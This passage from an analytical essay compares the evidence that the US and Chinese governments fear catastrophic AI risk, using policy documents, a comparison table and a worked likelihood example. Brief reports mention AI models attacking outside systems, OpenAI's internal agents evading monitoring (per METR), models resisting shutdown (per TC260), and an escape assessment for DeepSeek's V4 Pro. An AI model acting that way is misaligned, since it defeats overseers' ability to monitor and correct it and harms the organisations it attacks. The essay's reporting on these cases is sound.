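Sheehan told Thompson that Americans judge each advance in AI by whether it means artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close, because many of them reached that conclusion long ago. He said China's political leaders did not, and that they see AI as a technology that helps many industries. The official plans fit this account. Transformer notes that the AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. Leaders have less reason to fear losing control of machines if they don't expect them to surpass people soon.

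Some of Trump's advisers share this view of the technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Bessent takes the possibility more seriously. According to Sheehan, Bessent has said that it would be "all over" if America lost to China, because a superintelligent AI could let China destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. The catastrophe he fears would come from China controlling AI rather than from nobody controlling it.

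Loss of control is therefore a low priority for both governments, below growth and stability for China and below competition with China for the United States. American officials have, however, given cyberattacks a high priority since mid-2026.

### Do the people who worry have any power?

Lee thinks the Chinese institutions most interested in frontier risk have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Lee adds that Chinese developers usually worry less about a future model's dangerous abilities than about politically sensitive content that could lose them business now.

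Doubts about the authority of China's AI testers apply to the United States too. Asia Society finds that Beijing lacks "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator" and describes the American process for testing cyber abilities as "voluntary, contested, and incomplete". American testers have better access to unreleased models, but they can't stop a release either. In March 2025 Washington also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on a list of organisations with which Americans may not trade. AI Frontiers expected this to discourage even the scientific exchanges that the list permits.

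A related doubt is that the people in China who worry are scientists, not officials. Colville warns that the Party's goals for AI constrain individual scientists, so their fears may have little effect on policy. MIRI's memo shows how few people are involved, since three of its four entries on individual scholars are about Yi Zeng. But the memo also quotes an official. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people should keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". He was again speaking to foreigners, however.

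In the United States, the loudest warnings of 2026 came from company heads such as Amodei and academics such as Bengio. Some members of Congress agreed with them, but the president ridiculed them. Chinese scientists may have had more success with their leaders. Singer and colleagues say academics are often the main conduits for policy ideas in China, and thought a 2025 speech by Xi suggested that CnAISDA's founders might be influencing the leadership. Researchers used the term "intelligence explosion" long before it appeared in the Party journal *Qiushi*. On present evidence, the gap between worried experts and national leaders is wider in the United States than in China.

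### Does each government behave as if it were in a race?

Drexel and Kelley based much of their case against China on its haste. Xi has told the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*.

Washington is more open about racing than Beijing. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, describes the United States as publicly committed to winning the race, having removed Biden's rules "in service of speed" (NIPP, 2026). The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and finds that neither is regulated "in any meaningful sense". Just Security compared the two countries' 2025 plans and found that both governments want to manage AI's risks without constraining its development. Lee reports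 that Trump, before his September talks with Xi, wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

However, the two governments are racing towards somewhat different goals. Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. The government has put more effort into getting people and businesses to use AI. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe.

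For the most dangerous models, the doubt about racing therefore counts somewhat more against Washington. American rhetoric may also have weakened Chinese caution. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was in Shanghai when Trump's advisers published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China.

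### Doubts that people usually raise about Washington

Policy in Washington can change with an election. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's main AI order. NIPP notes that in May 2025 his Commerce Department also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports, two days before it was due to take effect. China's leaders do not face such elections, but they can also abandon a policy quickly. They enforced strict "Zero Covid" controls for almost three years and dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* gives Zero Covid as a recent example of how badly a Chinese political campaign can go.

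A second American problem is the influence of companies. Transformer reports that technology companies have invoked a race with China since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Opponents of a California safety bill used the same argument in 2024. In its advice to Trump on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. Samm Sacks called it an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done. Companies and technology executives also gave to Trump's inauguration fund, and several of his AI advisers came from technology companies or investment firms.

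Outside money may also have encouraged concern about AI. Under Biden, Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophes, funded both think tanks that helped shape policy and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Readers who discount Trump's calm because investors encouraged it may have a similar reason to discount Biden's alarm.

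Chinese companies have influence too. They help write the standard officials use to judge their chatbots, and Xi and Premier Li Qiang met DeepSeek's founder soon after the company released its R1 model. But Chinese companies can't fund election campaigns against officials who regulate them, and the Party can discipline them more easily than Washington can discipline American companies.

Critics also accuse the US government of sending mixed messages. Dylan Welch notes in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown while his administration ran a "strident" but nominally voluntary system for reviewing models before release. The Chinese government was no more consistent. In September 2026 TC260 published its strongest warning yet about loss of control, and the same month the foreign ministry responded to American warnings by criticising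 "fear-mongering".

| Doubt | China | United States | Counts more against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements are for foreigners | Xi warned foreign guests of loss of control | Main warnings on misuse are in orders to agencies | China |
| "Safety" means politics | Content tests decide which chatbots the public gets | Bias rules affect federal purchases | China |
| Catastrophe ranks low | Behind growth and stability | Behind beating China, except for cyberattacks | Neither |
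| Safety bodies lack power | No evaluator with clear authority | Good testers, voluntary process | Neither |
| Worried people aren't leaders | Mostly scientists, but some reach Xi | Mostly scientists and executives, whom Trump ridiculed | United States |
| Conduct shows a race | Mainly to adopt AI | Mainly to lead in building it | United States |
| Policy may reverse | If leaders change their minds | Also after elections | United States |
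| Companies shape policy | Through standards and meetings | Through money, staff and lobbying | United States |
| Messages conflict | Warnings and complaints of fear-mongering | "Hoax" posts and reviews of models | Neither |

The doubts differ in importance, so the number of rows on each side is not a score. The first two matter a great deal for judging concern because they affect what a leader's words mean. The doubt about reversals matters more to a foreign government deciding whether to rely on an agreement.

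### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see much more of what goes wrong in the United States than in China, and more of what the government does about it. The German Marshall Fund lists several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI models attacked systems outside their tests. Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised three organisations, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The list also includes a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, but the report cited for it comes from an American magazine, *Wired*.

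In October 2026 METR, an independent American non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's internal agents could avoid the company's monitoring in several ways. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for gaps. The next month METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. No comparable outside review of a Chinese company's internal systems seems to have become public.

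Chinese companies have begun to publish more about safety. In a column about their record, Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control.

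These differences affect what an observer should infer from silence. Suppose that in two years a worried government would take at least one costly precaution 60 times in 100, and an unworried one 10 times in 100. Suppose also that journalists or companies would reveal such a precaution nine times in ten in the United States and three times in ten in China. All these figures are invented. If an observer finds no precaution, the likelihood ratios are:

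$$\text{United States: }\frac{1-0.6\times0.9}{1-0.1\times0.9}\approx0.51\qquad\text{China: }\frac{1-0.6\times0.3}{1-0.1\times0.3}\approx0.85$$

An observer who began at even odds and saw the same silence from both governments would become 34 per cent confident that the American government was worried and 46 per cent confident that the Chinese government was. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of unconcern in China, but secrecy can't turn it into evidence of concern, and the estimate for China still falls. (The American government has not actually been silent, because the Commerce Department's restrictions of June 2026 are public.)

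Secrecy can also hide recklessness. CNAS has argued that the Party censors news of accidents. If Chinese companies and officials report a smaller share of their incidents than American ones do, comparing known incidents will make China look safer than it is. Most known incidents are American, partly because the leading companies are American and partly because people in the United States can find out about incidents there.

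### How long each policy may last

Chinese policy may last longer than American policy. The Central Committee's instruction to build an oversight system for AI runs until 2029, and ChinaTalk explains that provincial officials study the wording of national plans closely to learn what Beijing wants. ChinaTalk describes the American Action Plan as a list of recommendations that agencies will negotiate over. Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials recently announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI, which a later leader would find harder to abandon. According to *Qiushi*, the World AI Cooperation Organization that Li proposed in 2025 was established in Shanghai in 2026. Qing presents it mainly as an answer to calls from developing countries, not as a body to inspect dangerous models.

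But a government can keep a policy for years without being very concerned about catastrophic risk. The Central Committee did not name any catastrophic danger in its instruction, and China's targets for spreading AI agents also run until 2030. If catastrophic risk is a low priority in Beijing today, it may remain one because the government is stable.

American policy may change sooner because of the November 2026 midterms. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*). Before the vote, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a campaign group that raised more than $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates. Transformer judged afterwards that the industry's groups had done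 poorly and that groups favouring safety had done well (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

The election result is only modest evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. Candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and Transformer did not think AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The election is also not evidence of what Trump believes, and he can block any bill that lacks two-thirds support in both houses. The result does make strong legislation more likely, and subpoenas could uncover warnings or precautions that officials have kept secret. The election is therefore weak evidence of whether US officials are worried now, but better evidence of what the government will require of companies in 2028.

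### The cost of caution for the leader and the follower

American companies lead in building the most capable models, so a general slowdown would deprive Washington of an advantage that Beijing does not have. A government that is behind can recommend restraint more easily, since it might catch up while the leader waits. Xi therefore gives up less by calling for human control than an American president would. For the same reason, a US restriction on a leading model is stronger evidence of concern than a similar Chinese restriction would be, and a US refusal to slow down is weaker evidence of unconcern.

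This difference does not explain everything Beijing has done. If Beijing favoured restraint only because it was behind, it should have been pleased when American company heads proposed to slow down in September 2026. Instead, Guo asked everyone to promote the "open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua. Beijing had reason to reject Amodei's plan, but the foreign ministry could have welcomed a slowdown on other terms.

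Being behind may also make China less worried. According to Chorzempa, Chinese companies think the Americans are dealing with the hard problems of alignment (making AI do what people intend) and security, and that Chinese companies can build on that work later. If officials think the same way, they may believe in the danger but feel no hurry to act, because they expect American companies to face it first. Relying on that becomes riskier as Chinese models develop dangerous abilities of their own.

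### Private work on safety

Much of the evidence cited for American concern comes from private organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models, and METR reviews them. According to Thorbecke, employees at both companies are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. According to AI Frontiers, the Chinese safety field is far less mature in both research and policy. This matters a great deal for judging where a disaster is more likely to start, but it reveals little about what either government believes. For the same reason, Tencent's safety report and DeepSeek's policy on open weights do not count as evidence of Beijing's concern.

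An administration worried about AI risk might still build less testing capacity of its own if it trusted METR and the AI companies' testers. That would partly explain CAISI's small budget, but not Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax.

### What equal doubts can and can't prove

The symmetry argument requires consistent estimates for the two governments, but it doesn't determine whether to raise one or lower the other. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Washington is seriously worried and a 40 per cent chance that Beijing is. If the observer becomes convinced that the evidence for both is equally good, they could lower the figure for Washington to 40, raise the figure for Beijing to 70, or choose a figure in between for both.

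American failings are also poor evidence about China. Trump would have had the same reasons to call the danger a hoax whether or not Xi feared it. In the *Global Times* article *US AI race mind-set*, Chen Qingrui (2026) reports that Chinese experts accuse Washington of letting its anxiety about China distort its priorities. The accusation is largely fair, but it is no reason to think Beijing's priorities are better.

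A comparison with the United States can legitimately raise confidence that China's government is worried only by showing that a doubt about China would also apply to a government that was worried. Biden's government is a useful test because most observers would accept, given his 2023 order, that he was at least somewhat worried. Yet many of the doubts apply to his government too. He wanted to stay ahead of China, his testing institute could not block a release, and outside experts influenced his officials. If worried governments often have these features, they are weak evidence that China's government is unworried. An observer who had sharply lowered their estimate of China's concern because of them should reverse most of that reduction, but this would not raise the estimate above where it started. Any further increase has to come from Chinese evidence, such as Xi's words about loss of control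 or TC260's account of models that resist shutdown.

People who make the symmetry argument can also unintentionally skew the comparison by matching speakers of different rank. Comparing TC260's experts with Trump's social media posts makes China look far more worried, while comparing the Central Committee's vague instructions with Biden's detailed order makes the United States look far more worried. A fair comparison would match Xi with Trump, TC260 with the American standards agency, and Yi Zeng with Bengio.

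Two people may apply the same standards and still reach different conclusions because they started with different estimates. A speech with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises an estimate of 50 per cent to 55 per cent, and an estimate of 30 per cent to 34 per cent. A low starting estimate for China is fair if it rests on evidence about how its leaders have treated similar dangers, but not if it rests on a general dislike of the Communist Party or on past accidents that show incompetence more than indifference.

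Defenders of the symmetry argument have a good reply to the objection that it shows nothing about China, which is that they are addressing people who already credit Washington with concern about catastrophic AI risk. The reasoning Thompson describes, that America can't slow down because China won't, often comes from such people. They assume that Washington would be cautious if Beijing allowed it, although Washington has seldom acted on that concern. If the evidence for Beijing's concern is about as good, they have to credit Beijing too, stop crediting Washington, or point to a relevant difference, such as the ambiguity of *anquan*. Crediting Beijing would give them less reason to be sure that it would refuse to slow down, though a worried government might still refuse. If they stop crediting Washington, they can no longer treat China as the main obstacle to American caution.

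The reply doesn't work against someone who doubts that either government is concerned, or someone who doubts the danger itself. Trump has said that AI will not destroy humanity and that America should stay ahead, so evidence that Xi is worried would give him no reason to slow down.
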